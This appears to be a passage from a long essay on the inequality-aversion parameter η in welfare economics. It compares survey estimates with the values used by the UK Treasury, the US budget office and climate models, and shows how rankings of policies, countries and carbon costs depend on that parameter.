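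A preference for the status quo could explain both Finnish results. Opposing the transfer means keeping the existing taxes, and the more equal wages were close to what Finns actually earned, although the questionnaire did not mention this. In the Ontario survey, too, the incomes under the more equal policy were Canada's actual incomes. A survey could test this explanation by making the existing distribution the more unequal option. Status quo preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people who chose an imaginary society for a grandchild also gave answers that imply an η of 2 to 3.

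### An η that changes with the income gap

People may be consistent but the isoelastic formula wrong, so that η falls as the income gap between two people widens. This could explain part of the difference between the values of η from aid and from taxes. The 89 percent leak that gave an η of 0.54 for British aid to Zambia would give 1.6 for two people whose incomes differ by a factor of four.

But it does not explain the high value from Ontario, where the richest fifth had nine times the income of the poorest. It also does not reconcile many of the Finnish answers to the transfer and wage questions. In the η = 1 version of the transfer question, someone who opposes the transfer gives a euro for a person on €800 at most four times the weight of a euro for a person on €3,300. In the wage question, the more unequal wages would cost the low earner €290 and give the middle earner €240 more and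 the high earner €1,710 more. Someone who rejects them must give the low earner at least 6.7 times the weight of the high earner, assuming that the middle earner counts at least as much as the high earner. After tax, all three workers probably have between €800 and €3,300 a month, so if weights depend only on income and fall as it rises, someone who opposes the transfer should give the low earner at most four times the weight of the high earner, and so should not reject the more unequal wages.

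Venmans and Groom also found that η depended on which situations were compared, even when the gap between them stayed the same. One side always had 50 percent more forest, cleaner air or more fertile soil than the other. η was 2.9 when the two sides were regions at the same time, 2.0 when they were the present and a future with a worse environment, and 1.4 when the future environment was better. They got similar values when they repeated the experiment with new students three years later, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

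### Different moral questions

The Finnish transfer question is about whether the state should take more from people who earned their money and give it to people who may not be working. The wage question is about what people should be paid for their work. Someone can think that cleaners deserve better pay and also that the unemployed should not get more from taxpayers. Isoelastic functions cannot represent this view because they depend only on how much each person has, not on where the money came from.

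Pirttilä and Uusitalo found that respondents who thought income differences come from hard work were less likely to want equal wages, but this belief had almost no effect on their view of the transfer. Respondents who blamed the poor for their poverty were less likely to support the transfer. The estimated effect on their view of wages was nearly as large but not statistically significant, so blaming the poor does little to explain why the two questions got different answers.

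Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) surveyed questionnaire studies and laboratory experiments with real money in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*. They report that people care a great deal about where income differences come from, and that many reject the Pigou–Dalton principle, which every positive η satisfies. Measurement error affects the estimates, but the largest differences probably arise because people are answering different moral questions.

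### What an average would recommend

Averaging across methods can give advice that most respondents reject in both settings. An analyst who took the midpoint of the two Finnish limits, 0.5 and 3, would use an η of 1.75 and approve a transfer that loses 91 percent of the money, although most Finns with an opinion opposed one that loses half. The analyst would also choose the more unequal wages in the version for η = 1, where the true switching value is about 2, although only 9 percent of respondents wanted those wages.

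Averaging makes sense for repeated answers to the same question. Venmans and Groom's first group of students had an average η of 2.94 for inequality between regions, and the second had 2.88. Averaging the two reduces random error without mixing different judgements.

An analyst could instead use estimates of η from similar decisions, such as aid budgets for a policy that helps poor countries. Del Campo and colleagues see a practical case for this, because governments are unlikely to accept a much higher η for climate policy than for their other international policies. But they consider it ethically dubious to use one η at home and another abroad, because that contradicts the principle that all people should be treated equally.

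If the low values for transfers come from a belief that people are entitled to their earnings, a low η represents that belief poorly, because it would also reduce the priority given to poor neighbourhoods when a city decides where to build a clinic, even though nobody's earnings are at stake in that choice.

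## The values governments and international bodies use

Officials who appraise a road or a clean-air rule need a single value of η, even though the research supports several. Those who specify one mostly use a value from 1 to 1.4, which is well above the values found in leaky-bucket experiments and below the medians from surveys about whole societies. Most of these official values are estimates of η_u, the elasticity of marginal utility.

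### Two values in British guidance

The Green Book is the British Treasury's manual for comparing the costs and benefits of public spending proposals. Departments must follow it when they plan significant spending. The parameter appears in two parts of its method, with a different value in each.

The first is the discount rate, which reduces the value of costs and benefits that arrive later. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance issued in February 2026, gives the formula

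r = δ + L + μg.

Here δ (0.5 percent) accounts for society's impatience, L (1 percent) accounts for catastrophic risks, g is the expected annual growth in consumption per person (2 percent), and μ is the elasticity of marginal utility. With μ = 1, the rate is 3.5 percent. The rate includes μg because people are expected to be richer in future, so an extra pound will do less for them.

With μ = 1.3, the discount rate would be 4.1 percent, and with μ = 1.5 it would be 4.5 percent. A benefit of £1 million in 30 years is worth about £356,000 today at 3.5 percent, £300,000 at 4.1 percent and £267,000 at 4.5 percent. As long as the economy grows, a more egalitarian value of μ lowers the estimated value of long-term projects, because it gives less weight to benefits for future generations, who will be richer than people today.

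HM Treasury cites three values: 1.0 from its own 2003 manual, 1.3 from Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, and 1.5 from Groom and Maddison. It uses 1.0 without explaining why it prefers the lowest.

The second use is in distributional weights, which multiply people's gains and losses by a factor that depends on their income. A group's weight is the ratio of a reference income to the group's income, raised to the power of the parameter. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, gives the parameter as 1.3. At that value, a pound for someone on half the reference income counts as £2.46, and one for someone on twice the reference income counts as 41p.

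The two values produce different weights for the same income gap. After 30 years of 2 percent growth, the average person will consume 1.81 times as much as today. The discounting formula gives a pound for that future person 55 percent of the weight of a pound today, before any allowance for impatience or risk. The distributional formula gives a pound for someone alive now who is 1.81 times as rich as the reference person only 46 percent of the weight of a pound for the reference person.

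The difference between the η values of 1 and 1.3 looks more like an inconsistency than a deliberate ethical position. The higher value could in principle include some priority for the worse off. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption and someone consumes ten times the level that counts as zero well-being, a γ of about 0.7 would raise η from 1 to 1.3. But the 1.3 originally came from a direct estimate of η_u, and a prioritarian would have the same reason to give less weight to better-off people in the future.

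Distributional weights are only one part of an appraisal. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* lists six factors in value for money, including how costs and benefits fall on different social groups and places. It defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, so its weights are for comparing people within one country. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the new edition's stronger guidance to use these weights where relevant.

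### How life-satisfaction data give 1.3

Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell based their estimate in *The marginal utility of income* (2008) on six large surveys in which people reported their income and how happy or satisfied they were. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005.

They assumed that a person's reported happiness depends on income, through the isoelastic formula, and on other characteristics such as age and employment. They could then transform everyone's income using different values of the elasticity and see how well each value predicted reported happiness. The best-fitting value ranged from 1.19 to 1.34 across the six surveys, and the combined estimate was 1.26, which the Treasury rounds to 1.3.

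With an elasticity of 1, which gives a logarithmic curve, each doubling of income adds the same amount to life satisfaction. With 1.26, each doubling adds about 16 percent less than the one before. If going from £10,000 to £20,000 raises life satisfaction by 0.50 points, going from £20,000 to £40,000 raises it by 0.42, and going from £40,000 to £80,000 raises it by 0.35. Distinguishing 1.26 from 1 therefore means detecting a fairly small departure from the logarithmic curve, but the effect on weights is larger. Someone with a fifth of another person's income gets 5 times the weight when the elasticity is 1, and 7.6 times when it is 1.26.

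Happiness may also increase income, perhaps because cheerful people do better at work. If so, the estimated effect of income on happiness would be too large. This would bias the estimated elasticity only if the effect were exaggerated by a different proportion for the poor than for the rich.

The method, like Layard and Oparina's later survey, assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in well-being. Layard and his co-authors tested one way this could fail. If people are reluctant to use the top of the scale, a small rise in the happiest people's reported scores may hide a large improvement. They found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24. That result is reassuring, but the test covers only this distortion.

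### The 2026 review and the Treasury's response

Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, economists at the universities of York and Exeter, completed their review in June 2026. They judged that the elasticity of marginal utility in Britain is most likely between 1 and 1.5. The Treasury's value for discounting is at the bottom of that range. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.25 for both discounting and distributional weights, which is lower than the 1.5 from the earlier study Groom co-wrote.

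They wanted a single value mainly for simplicity, and because the experts and others they consulted thought the existing value of 1.0 was too low. Using a single value makes sense for a utilitarian. If the weight on a pound depends only on how much good it does, equally rich people should get the same weight whichever year they live in, apart from any separate adjustment for time. But the public may not see the two decisions as equivalent. In an experiment by Groom and Frank Venmans, students were more averse to inequality between regions than between the present and the future. Using a single official value means either overriding that difference or treating it as a mistake.

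On its own, raising the elasticity to 1.25 would have increased the discount rate. Freeman and Groom also proposed lowering expected growth to 1.5 percent and subtracting 0.5 percent for the danger of rare economic disasters. Without the separate allowance for risk, their calculation is

0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent.

They rounded this to 2 percent after comparing it with government bond yields, a stakeholder survey and guidance in other countries. They then added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical public project, which gave a headline rate of 3 percent.

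The Treasury published its response to the Green Book discount rate review on 28 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026). According to the University of York (2026), ministers cut the headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

The Treasury can use the new headline rate of 2 percent without committing to an elasticity of 1.25, because the rate was a judgement based on several kinds of evidence. Before the allowance for risk, the review's formula gives 1.5 percent with an elasticity of 1 and 2.25 percent with an elasticity of 1.5. The rate also does not affect how an appraisal weights rich and poor people who are alive at the same time.

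### Weighting a transport scheme

These weights can be hard to apply, for example in transport. Suppose a faster bus service helps passengers whose incomes are half the national median. With the median as the reference income and a parameter of 1.3, each pound of benefit to them counts as £2.46.

The analyst first has to put a price on the time they save. British transport appraisals normally value an hour of leisure or commuting time at a national average for all travellers. Suppose this average is £10, and people will pay for time in proportion to their income. The bus passengers would then pay only £5 for the hour, so using £10 already gives them double weight. Multiplying the £10 by 2.46, the weight at η = 1.3, gives £24.60, the same result as weighting the £5 at η = 2.3. The correct figure at η = 1.3 is £12.30, which is £5 multiplied by 2.46. The same problem arises when an analyst uses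 one value for reductions in the risk of death for both rich and poor.

Who ends up with the benefit may also be unclear. If the faster service makes the neighbourhood more attractive, rents may rise until landlords have captured most of the gain, which an appraisal that looks only at bus passengers would miss. A pound for a landlord on twice the median income has only a sixth of the weight of a pound for a passenger on half the median.

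Analysts often lack data on individual passengers' incomes and may have to use an area's average income instead. In a neighbourhood where half the people earn £10,000 and half earn £30,000, the average is £20,000. If that is also the reference income, everyone gets a weight of 1. But if both groups receive the same benefit, the correct average weight is about 1.5, because the poorer group has a weight of 2.46 and the richer group 0.59. If only the richer group benefits, a weight of 1 is too high. Freeman and Groom support using welfare weights for differences between places, but only to the extent that income differences capture what matters about distribution.

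They also advise the Treasury to consider carefully whether to use mean or median consumption as the reference. Suppose the mean is 20 percent above the median. Switching from the median to the mean raises every weight by 27 percent when the parameter is 1.3. This makes no difference if the analyst weights all costs and benefits with the same reference. But if the analyst weights the passengers' benefits and leaves the taxpayers' costs unweighted, the scheme's benefits look 27 percent larger even though inequality aversion hasn't changed.

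### The United States

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on analysing proposed regulations. The November 2023 revision allowed agencies to weight the costs and benefits of different income groups. Each group's weight was its median income divided by the national median, raised to the power of −1.4, so a dollar for a group with half the national median income counted as $2.64.

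The budget office called 1.4 a reasonable estimate of the income elasticity of marginal utility. It based both the figure and its justification for the weights on empirical research on that elasticity.

In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. That version calls for agencies to describe how a rule affects different groups but gives no formula for weighting them.

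Adding up unweighted dollars is equivalent to setting η at zero. A rule that costs poor families $90 million and saves rich families $100 million then has a positive total. With η = 1.4, the total is positive only if the rich families have less than about 1.08 times the income of the poor ones. A separate description of who gains and who loses helps a decision-maker notice the loss to poor families, but the unweighted total still counts every dollar equally.

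### Climate damages, human development and income statistics

The German Environment Agency uses an elasticity of 1 in its estimates of the damage from greenhouse gas emissions. The resulting weights compare people in different countries, unlike British distributional weights. A €1 loss to someone with a tenth of the reference income counts as €10. With an elasticity of 1.3, it would count as about €20.

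The United Nations Development Programme uses the same number in its Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, but to measure what people have. The ordinary index combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. The adjusted index reduces each component by its Atkinson index with the parameter set at 1, which replaces the average with the geometric mean. If half the population lives to 40 and half to 80, the average is 60 years but the geometric mean is 56.6, about 6 percent lower.

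A drawback of this choice is that the geometric mean of schooling would be zero, because many people have had none. The Development Programme therefore adds one year to everyone's schooling before it measures inequality. In a population where half have no schooling and half have ten years, this reduces the measured loss from inequality from 100 percent to 45 percent. The added year affects the result as much as many disagreements about the parameter would.

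The US Census Bureau publishes the Atkinson index of household income for parameters of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If one person has five times the income of another, these values imply that a small transfer from the richer to the poorer is worth making even if up to 33, 55 or 70 percent of it is lost. Because all three parameters are below 1, households with zero income do not automatically push the index to its maximum. The budget office's 1.4, which was an official federal weighting value for a little over a year, is almost twice the highest of the three. The budget office intended it for use in decisions, whereas the Bureau publishes its results as statistics.

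| Body and use | Parameter | Weight at half the reference level |
|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, discounting (February 2026) | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| HM Treasury, distributional weights | 1.3 | 2.46 |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal for both | 1.25 | 2.38 |
| US budget office, 2023 revision (optional) | 1.4 | 2.64 |
| US budget office, 2003 version (no weights) | 0 | 1.00 |
| German Environment Agency, climate damages | 1 | 2.00 |
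| UN Development Programme, adjusted index | 1 | 2.00 |
| US Census Bureau, inequality tables | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1.19, 1.41, 1.68 |

### Money without priority

The values from the British Treasury, the US budget office and the German agency all concern the marginal utility of money. HM Treasury defines its parameter as "how the average person's wellbeing will change as their consumption changes". A government could use such a number while giving everyone's well-being the same weight.

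Britain's HM Treasury discounts benefits to health and life at 1.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent because it removes the term μg. It reasons that an extra year of life will not do a person less good just because incomes have risen. That is a sound reason for a utilitarian. But a prioritarian who expects future people to have better lives would still give their extra years somewhat less weight, and removing the whole term gives no such priority to people today, who are worse off.

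The distinction between weighting income and weighting well-being is easy to lose in practice. Freeman and Groom write that someone with half another person's income gets 2.4 times the weight on "their wellbeing". On the utilitarian interpretation, the extra weight applies to an additional pound for the poorer person, and both people's well-being counts equally. Freeman and Groom also describe their two parameters, inequality aversion and the elasticity of marginal utility, as conceptually similar. But if the elasticity is a fact about individuals, setting the two equal gives no extra weight to the well-being of the worse off.

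Adding priority might not change the weights on income much. Suppose one person has twice the income of another and, as a result, a life satisfaction of 7.5 rather than 7. If the government adopts the γ of 0.48 that Layard and Oparina found in the British public, the weight on a pound for the poorer person rises from 2.46 to 2.55 times the weight for the richer one. But if two people have the same income and one has a life satisfaction of 3 and the other 7, the less satisfied person gets 1.5 times the weight. Priority would matter most for people whose lives go badly because of illness, loneliness or something else that is not reflected in their income, and who therefore get no extra weight under the official income weights.

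The statistical indices are harder to classify. The UN index applies its parameter directly to years of life and schooling, so the parameter reflects more than the diminishing value of money. Its aversion to unequal lifespans and education could rest on a belief that extra years do less good to those who already have many, or on priority for those who have few. The Census Bureau's parameters for income are equally ambiguous.

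### Whether to fix one value

Officials have good reason to use the same value for every proposal, because the choice of value can decide whether a scheme is approved. Suppose a scheme costs taxpayers on the median income £100 million and gives £40 million of benefits to people on half the median. The weighted benefits are £80 million with a parameter of 1, £98 million with 1.3 and £113 million with 1.5. The scheme fails at 1.3, the Treasury's value, but passes at 1.5, the top of Freeman and Groom's range. If departments could choose their own values, an official who wanted the scheme approved could pick 1.5 and cite respectable research. Another department with a better scheme might lose the money because its analyst had chosen a more cautious value.

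Using one value for both discounting and distribution also limits a department's ability to choose values that favour its own projects. A department that wants to build flood defences in a poor area would prefer a high value for its distributional weights and a low one for its discount rate, but it would have to use the same value for both.

For the sake of consistency, Freeman and Groom would let departments depart from the standard discount rate only for differences in maturity or risk, under Treasury rules. They would also stop analysts from testing alternative discount rates, because they think the result should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. This would end the existing requirement that projects lasting more than 50 years include a second calculation with no allowance for impatience. The Treasury introduced that calculation in response to ethical objections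 to discounting future people, but does not require a calculation with a different elasticity.

The argument against a single value is that it can make a moral decision look technical. A minister who reads that a scheme has weighted benefits of £98 million may not realise that the figure depends on a judgement about how much a pound to a poor person should count. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026), a submission from a research centre at the London School of Economics, lists inequality aversion among the ethical considerations that the Treasury's approach allows a government to take into account. If inequality aversion is an ethical matter, economists can help by estimating η_u, but their estimate cannot show that zero is the right degree of priority.

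Governments can also keep a value long after the evidence has changed. In February 2026 the Treasury still used its 2003 value for discounting, although it cited two higher estimates. Freeman and Groom propose a review at least every five years, but it would focus on economic growth and reviewing the other parameters would be optional, so the elasticity could easily go unexamined again. The United States had the opposite problem when a new president ordered the 1.4 value withdrawn about 14 months after its adoption.

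Analysts need not each choose their own value to meet these objections. An appraisal could use one official parameter for its main result and also show the unweighted gains and losses of each income group. HM Treasury already asks analysts to calculate switching values, the values of key assumptions at which an option would stop being good value for money. In the example above, the scheme breaks even at a parameter of 1.32. A minister told this would know that the case against the scheme was weak and depended on a disputed judgement. Using the official parameter in every appraisal would still keep the main results comparable across schemes.

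Freeman and Groom similarly suggest that, for projects affecting several generations, analysts report the undiscounted benefits and costs over time so that people can discuss fairness separately. Fairness between rich and poor people alive today seems to deserve equally open discussion.

Fixing the parameter does little to stop officials from influencing an appraisal's result if they can still decide whether to use weights. Freeman and Groom found that British government appraisals apply welfare weights inconsistently, and recommended making them routine. Deciding whether to use weights gives an official more influence than disputing the parameter. For people on half the reference income, raising the parameter from 1 to 1.5 increases the weight by 41 percent, but going from no weights to the official parameter of 1.3 increases it by 146 percent.

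## How far the ranking of outcomes depends on the value

Some decisions depend heavily on η, as with the scheme that fails at 1.3 and passes at 1.5. But if one outcome is better than another at every value of η from zero upwards, an analyst can rank the two without settling any of the disagreements about η.

### When the value makes no difference

Suppose one policy gives three people incomes of 20, 35 and 50, and another gives them 18, 36 and 46. Adding up the incomes from the poorest person to the richest gives running totals of 20, 55 and 105 under the first policy, and 18, 54 and 100 under the second. The first policy's total is higher at every step, even though its middle person has less. Economists call this generalized Lorenz dominance. Atkinson showed in 1970 that when two distributions have the same mean, the dominant one ranks higher at every positive value of the inequality-aversion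 parameter. Anthony Shorrocks extended the result to different means in 1983.

The reason is that two steps turn the second policy into the first. Moving 1 from the middle person to the poorest gives 19, 35 and 46. Giving 1 more to the poorest and 4 to the richest then gives 20, 35 and 50. An observer with a positive η approves of both steps, and an observer with η = 0 is indifferent to the transfer and approves of the gains. Whenever one distribution dominates another, a series of such transfers and gains turns the dominated distribution into the other. The equally distributed equivalents are 35.0 for the first policy and 33.3 for the second at η = 0, 32.7 and 31.0 at η = 1, and 30.4 and 28.6 at η = 2.

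The result holds for every additive function that favours gains and gives more weight to poorer people, so the choice between isoelastic and exponential weights does not matter either. It does not apply to people who reject the principle of transfers, as many survey respondents do.

One policy can dominate another only if its total income and its lowest income are both at least as high. If one policy has the higher total and the other has the higher lowest income, the ranking always depends on η. The policy with the higher total ranks first at η = 0, but the other ranks first once η is large enough.

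However, running totals can cross even when the ranking is the same at every η. Incomes of 11, 19 and 70 have running totals of 11, 30 and 100, while incomes of 10, 21 and 30 have totals of 10, 31 and 61. Neither distribution dominates, but the first ranks higher at every η, although some concave functions that are not isoelastic rank the second higher.

### Three policies and their switching values

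Suppose a government must choose between three policies. Policy A gives three people incomes of 10, 40 and 70, Policy B gives them 20, 35 and 50, and Policy C gives them 22, 30 and 40. Each step from A to C raises the lowest income and reduces the total, so no policy dominates another. The table shows the policies' equally distributed equivalents.

| η | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
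| 0 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 30.7 | A |
| 0.5 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 30.2 | A |
| 1 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 29.8 | B |
| 2 | 21.5 | 30.4 | 28.9 | B |
| 3 | 16.6 | 28.4 | 28.1 | B |
| 4 | 14.3 | 26.8 | 27.4 | C |
| without limit | 10.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | C |

A switching value is an η at which two options are equally good. It usually has no formula, but it is easy to find by trial. Policy A ranks above Policy B at 0.5 and below it at 1, so the switching value lies between them. At the midpoint, 0.75, A scores 32.9 and B scores 33.3, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.75. Repeatedly halving the range gives 0.70. The same procedure gives 3.32 for B and C. For A and C it gives about 1.06, which matters only if B is unavailable.

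Policy A is best under most of the leaky-bucket estimates. Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment gave an estimate of 0.53 with real payments, which puts A first, and 0.76 with hypothetical ones, which puts B first. B is also best at every official value between 1 and 1.4 and at most values inferred from income taxes. At the Ontario survey's estimate of 3.27, B is still best, but only just, and the confidence interval of 1.7 to 4.9 extends well into the range where C is best. B is therefore best for any η between 1 and 3, but the whole range of published estimates does not rule out any of the three policies.

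The switching values do not measure how much worse one policy is than another. At η = 2, the equally distributed equivalent is 29 percent lower under Policy A than under B. At η = 3, it is only about 1 percent lower under C than under B. Across all values of η, B is never more than 12.5 percent below the best policy, whereas A can be 55 percent below it and C 23 percent. An analyst who is very unsure about η might therefore choose B.

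Near a switching value, the two policies have almost the same score, so a mistake about η matters little by the observer's own standard. It may still matter a great deal to the people affected. At η = 0.7, Policies A and B both score about 33.4, but the poorest person has twice as much under B.

The ranking of two options can also switch more than once as η rises. Incomes of 11, 12 and 80 have a higher total and a higher minimum than incomes of 10, 40 and 50, so they rank higher when η is zero or very large. But they rank lower for every η between about 0.12 and 6.2, because the middle person has 12 instead of 40. An analyst who tested only η = 0 and η = 10 would wrongly conclude that the ranking did not depend on η.

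### Comparing countries

When Atkinson applied his index to international data, the ranking of countries depended heavily on the degree of inequality aversion. The ranking can change with this value even when countries have the same average income. Suppose country P consists of three equal groups with incomes of 10, 45 and 45, and country Q has groups with 13, 27 and 60. P's bottom group is poorer, but Q has a wider gap between the middle and the top.

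| η | Atkinson index, country P | Atkinson index, country Q | More equal country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.087 | P |
| 0.75 | 0.132 | 0.130 | Q |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.172 | Q |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.311 | Q |

The switching value is about 0.69. Q would therefore rank as the more equal country at the US Census Bureau's parameter of 0.75 and the UN's parameter of 1, but not at the Bureau's other two parameters, 0.25 and 0.5. The ranking changes because a higher η gives more weight to the poorest group. If a league table uses a single parameter, readers cannot tell whether a country's position would change with a different one.

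### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne. Economists compare it with the cost of cutting emissions, so a change in its value can reverse a climate policy decision. A higher η raises it by giving more weight to damage in poor countries, but lowers it by giving less weight to damage in a richer future.

Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, estimated both effects with FUND, a model that divides the world into 16 regions and runs until 2300. The figures below are in dollars per tonne of carbon, valued as if an average American bore the damage, with future well-being discounted at 1 percent a year.

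| Scenario | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUND's default, moderate growth | 264 | 263 | 296 |
| A1B, fastest growth | 154 | 47 | 12 |
| A2, slowest growth | 313 | 351 | 407 |
| B1, strong growth, population falls after 2050 | 68 | 3 | −29 |
| B2, similar to the default | 226 | 212 | 224 |

In the fast-growing scenario A1B, raising η discounts future damage much more heavily, and the cost falls by more than 90 percent as η rises from 0.5 to 1.2. In A2, where people stay poorer for longer, the extra weight on poor regions matters more and the cost rises. In B1 the cost becomes negative, because some effects of warming are benefits in FUND, and these outweigh the damage once the analyst discounts the distant future heavily enough.

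In scenario A1B, a measure that costs Americans $100 for each tonne of carbon it prevents is worth taking at η = 0.5 but not at η = 1. In A2, the same measure is worth taking at all three values. In B2, a measure costing $220 per tonne is worth taking at 0.5, not at 1, and again at 1.2, so double switching can happen in practice. How sensitive climate policy is to η therefore depends on the scenario.

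Del Campo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that inequality aversion can matter as much as the discount rate. The FUND results support this only for some scenarios. In the default scenario, the cost hardly changes between η = 0.5 and η = 1, but at η = 1, raising the annual discount rate on future well-being from zero to 3 percent lowers the cost from $1,097 to slightly below zero.

### Who bears the damage within a region

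FUND uses the average income of each region, so a poor farmer and a rich banker in the same region get the same weight. Anthoff and his co-authors partly corrected for this by using the average income of each country within a region. In scenario A1B, at η = 1 and a 1 percent discount, this raised the cost from $47 to $62 if inequality within regions stays as it is, to $51 if it gradually disappears, and to $97 if it widens. More detailed income data can therefore roughly double the result without any change in η.

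The correction assumed that climate damage costs everyone in a region the same amount of money. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) examined what happens when damage falls more heavily on some people than on others. It added more detail about inequality within each region to RICE, another regional model of the climate and the economy. According to Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Could Cost More Than We Thought*, the new model gave the same results as RICE when damage was proportional to income. When damage was inversely proportional to income, the results were close to those of the Stern Review, the 2006 British report that recommended rapid cuts in emissions.

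A small example shows why the pattern of damage matters so much. Two people in a region have incomes of 1,000 and 5,000, and climate change costs them 60 in total. If each loses 1 percent, the losses are 10 and 50. At η = 1 the weighted loss is 10/1,000 + 50/5,000 = 0.02, the same as an analyst would get by giving both people the average income of 3,000. If the poorer person loses 50 and the richer person loses 10, the weighted loss is 50/1,000 + 10/5,000 = 0.052, or 2.6 times as much. At η = 2 the second pattern is 4.2 times as bad as the first, and at η = 0 the two are equally bad.

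Analysts therefore have to consider η together with who bears the damage. A high η strengthens the case for cutting emissions a lot if the poor suffer most of the harm, but only a little if the rich do. Evidence about who loses from drought or heat could change the ranking of climate policies more than another survey about η would.

### The income used as a reference

Weighted climate damage, like the distributional weights in the Green Book, depends on a reference income, and a higher reference income makes every figure larger. The table gives Anthoff and colleagues' results for scenario A1B with η = 1 and a 1 percent discount rate.

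| Reference person | Damage in dollars per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|
| Average person in Japan and South Korea | 61.9 |
| Average American | 47.0 |
| World average | 8.8 |
| Average person in South Asia | 0.8 |
| Average person in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.6 |

The highest figure is about 100 times the lowest. By comparison, raising η from 0.5 to 1.2 in the same scenario reduces the American figure by a factor of about 12. The choice of reference also matters more when η is higher. In this model the average American consumes about 79 times as much as the average person in sub-Saharan Africa, so the American and sub-Saharan African figures differ by a factor of about 9 at η = 0.5 and 190 at η = 1.2.

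As in British appraisals, the reference can change a ranking only if the analyst compares weighted damage with unweighted costs. Suppose preventing a tonne of carbon emissions costs Americans $20. The measure is worth taking, because the $20 should be compared with $47.0, the damage figure that uses an average American as the reference. An analyst who compares the $20 with the world-average figure of $8.8 will wrongly reject the measure, because $20 from an average American is equivalent to only about $3.70 from a person with the world's average income.

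For this reason, Anthoff and his co-authors recommend using the average income of the region carrying out the analysis. The advice works when that region also pays for the policy. If people in sub-Saharan Africa had to pay $5 to prevent the same tonne, the measure would not be worthwhile, because the damage is equivalent to a loss of only 60 cents for someone with their income.

Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, found the same dependence when they added priority for the worse off. They used RICE and gave future well-being the same weight as present well-being. With γ = 1, well-being set to zero at consumption of $500 a year, and an American as the reference person, the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide is between $2,000 and $5,100, depending on the elasticity of marginal utility, η_u, which they varied between 0 and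 3. The figures are far lower when the reference is Africa, or when the present generation shares the cost across regions in proportion to consumption.

The choice of reference income matters more under prioritarianism, because priority adds to the weight on poorer people. With logarithmic utility, a utilitarian who converts damage to someone on $2,500 into the dollars of someone on $50,000 multiplies it by 20. A prioritarian with γ = 1 and the same zero point of $500 multiplies it by about 57.

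A higher γ can raise or lower the cost of carbon. If the reference region is poorer today than any region will be in future, a higher γ gives its present sacrifice more weight relative to later damage, and the cost falls. With a rich reference region, the cost can rise or fall. Adler and his co-authors also found that a little priority can partly substitute for a discount rate. If extra money is equally valuable to everyone and the future is not discounted, the model gives costs above $10,000 a tonne, which would require enormous sacrifices today. A γ of only 0.3 avoids this, because the sacrifices would make the present generation worse off and so increase the weight on its losses.

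The zero point generally had less influence than η_u or γ in these calculations, but a very low zero point can make γ almost irrelevant. With logarithmic utility, a person on $50,000 has 6.6 times the well-being of a person on $1,000 if the zero point is $500, but only 1.6 times if it is $1.

### Optimal tax rates

A choice between separate policies can flip suddenly as η rises, but a tax rate can adjust gradually. Solving the inverse-optimum formula for the top rate, instead of for the weight g on top earners' money, gives

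τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e),

where e is again the elasticity of taxable income and a describes how far top incomes extend above the threshold. The table keeps a at 1.5 and assumes that top earners have ten times the disposable income of the people who benefit from the revenue, so g = 10^(−η).

| η | Best top rate if e = 0.57 | Best top rate if e = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 59% |
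| 0.5 | 44% | 73% |
| 1 | 51% | 78% |
| 2 | 54% | 80% |
| without limit | 54% | 80% |

Most of the change in the best top tax rate happens below η = 0.5. Once η reaches 1, top earners' losses count for so little that the best rate is close to the one that raises the most revenue, and raising η further barely changes it. People who disagree about whether η is 1 or 3 can therefore agree on the top rate to within about three percentage points, provided they agree on how taxpayers respond. Disagreements over whether η is 0.2 or 1, or over the elasticity, matter much more.

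Tuomala and Weinzierl found a similar pattern when they calculated whole tax schedules. They again gave people's utility an exponential weight, e^(−ku), with k = 0 for a utilitarian. Marginal tax rates generally rose with k. They changed a lot between k = 0 and k = 1, but only a little between k = 1 and caring only about the worst-off person.

Their results also show that giving more priority to the worse off does not always make marginal rates rise with income. When only the worst-off person counted, the marginal rate fell steadily as income rose, because the government wanted as much revenue as possible for the poorest and had no interest in reducing inequality among everyone else. Average tax rates still rose with income, more steeply than under the other objectives, so the system redistributed more overall. The pattern of marginal rates also depended on how unequal earning abilities were.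 With very unequal abilities, marginal rates rose until around the 98th percentile under a utilitarian objective and the 96th when k was 1. With less unequal abilities, they fell as income rose.

*Optimal Income Taxes, Transfers and Inequality for an Atkinson-Based Social Welfare Function* (Sattinger 2017) applies the isoelastic function to utility, with γ at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and holds total tax revenue constant. Each increase in γ raised the marginal tax rate for all workers except those with the very lowest and highest wages, whose marginal rate was zero at every γ. Compared with the utilitarian tax (γ = 0), a positive γ left workers up to about the 63rd percentile with more after-tax income and those above with less, and almost everyone worked less.

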